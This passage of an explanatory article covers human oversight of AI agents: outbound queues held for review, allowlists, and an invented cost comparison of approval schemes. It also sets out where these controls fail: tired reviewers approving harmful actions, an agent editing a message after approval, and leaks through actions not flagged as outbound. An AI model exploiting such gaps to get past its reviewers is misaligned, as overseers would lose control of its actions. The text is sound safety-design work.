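This suggests letting the agent work freely inside the sandbox and having somebody review what leaves it. Witchel's slides similarly recommend that file edits go ahead without a prompt, because the developer can reverse them, but that the agent always ask before it posts a comment or uploads code to a shared project. OpenAI takes a similar approach when it runs Codex internally, with network rules that allow expected destinations, block unwanted ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

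For messages and uploads, a developer can add an outgoing queue. When the agent "sends" an email, the software puts it in the queue and lets the agent carry on. A reviewer later sees the complete message and either releases or deletes it. Rollback also works while the message is in the queue, because restoring an earlier checkpoint and deleting the draft will undo the action.

Engineers who design crash recovery have long faced this difficulty, which they call the output commit problem. A system can restore its own state but can't take back what it has already sent, so it should hold each output until it knows it won't need to roll back to a point before sending it. Software can determine this in an ordinary system, but when an agent sends email, somebody also has to judge whether the email should go out at all.

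The queue should show what would be sent and who would get it, including decoded attachments, the members of any mailing list and the addresses of external images. The software then has to send exactly what the reviewer approved, because the approval is worthless if the agent can edit the message afterwards. The reviewer also needs permission to read the contents, since showing medical letters to the wrong colleague is itself a leak.

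Some email programs have an "undo send" button that works by delaying the message for a few seconds. A longer delay gives people more time to notice a mistake, but they can recall the message only before it is sent. If a queue releases everything automatically after an hour and nobody looks at it, the leak happens an hour later. Confidential messages should therefore wait until someone decides whether to send them, however long that takes.

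Shi and DiFranzo (2026) similarly argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that asking for consent after a message has arrived is too late. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, chosen for their technical detail. Only six clearly described where a person or policy could stop an action, and only two clearly described recovery.

A queue doesn't suit all traffic. An agent that looks up a page or downloads a package needs the response before it can continue, so these requests need an allowlist instead, despite its gaps. Urgent work is also a problem, because a customer service agent whose replies wait until Monday may be of little use. An automated reviewer could release routine replies and pass doubtful ones to a person, but it would miss some leaks.

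### A worked example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. A company runs an agent 1,000 times. Fifty runs damage files, and repairing the damage from a checkpoint costs $20 per run. Two runs leak important data, at an average cost of $50,000 per leak.

If the agent asks for approval of every action, it produces 30,000 prompts, and each costs $0.20 in reviewer time. The reviewers soon tire and catch 10% of the errors and leaks. If it asks only about outbound actions, it produces 1,000 prompts. Each costs $1 in reviewer time, and the reviewers catch 60% of the leaks.

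| Cost | Rollback only | Approval of everything | Approval of outbound actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' time | $0 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| File errors | $1,000 | $900 | $1,000 |
| Leaks | $100,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total** | **$101,000** | **$96,900** | **$42,000** |

Requiring approval for every action prevents only $100 of file damage, because repairs are cheap and reviewers miss most of the errors. Nearly all the savings from reviewing outbound actions come from preventing leaks.

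This result depends on the assumption that reviewers catch 60% of leaks when they have fewer prompts to read. If they still caught only 10%, the total for outbound approval would be $92,000, not much better than approving everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports the general idea but doesn't establish the 60% figure. It argues that a reviewer who gets five requests will read them carefully, while one who gets hundreds may approve a malicious action without noticing.

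Anthropic's experiment suggests less optimistic assumptions. Suppose reviewers who see only outbound actions catch 17% of leaks, as testers did early in a session, and reviewers who see every prompt catch 5% of all harmful actions, as testers did after answering 50 prompts. Outbound approval then costs $85,000, and approval of everything costs $101,950, slightly more than no approval. However, the testers saw bare commands, and Anthropic didn't test whether people do better with a readable message and a list of its recipients.

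Whether outbound approval is worth the money also depends on how much a leak costs. With the original catch rates, approval costs $1,000 and prevents 1.2 leaks, so it is worthwhile only if a leak costs more than about $830. Rollback alone may be sensible for an agent that handles only public documents. A hospital would have trouble putting a price on the leak of a patient's diagnosis, and the patient might not accept the hospital's figure.

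The example also assumes that every leak happens through an action the software recognises as outbound. If half the leaks happen some other way, the total for outbound approval rises from $42,000 to $72,000, even though the reviewers are just as careful. Failing to recognise an outbound action is a realistic mistake, as Waghmare and Sufi found when they treated web visits as ordinary reading.
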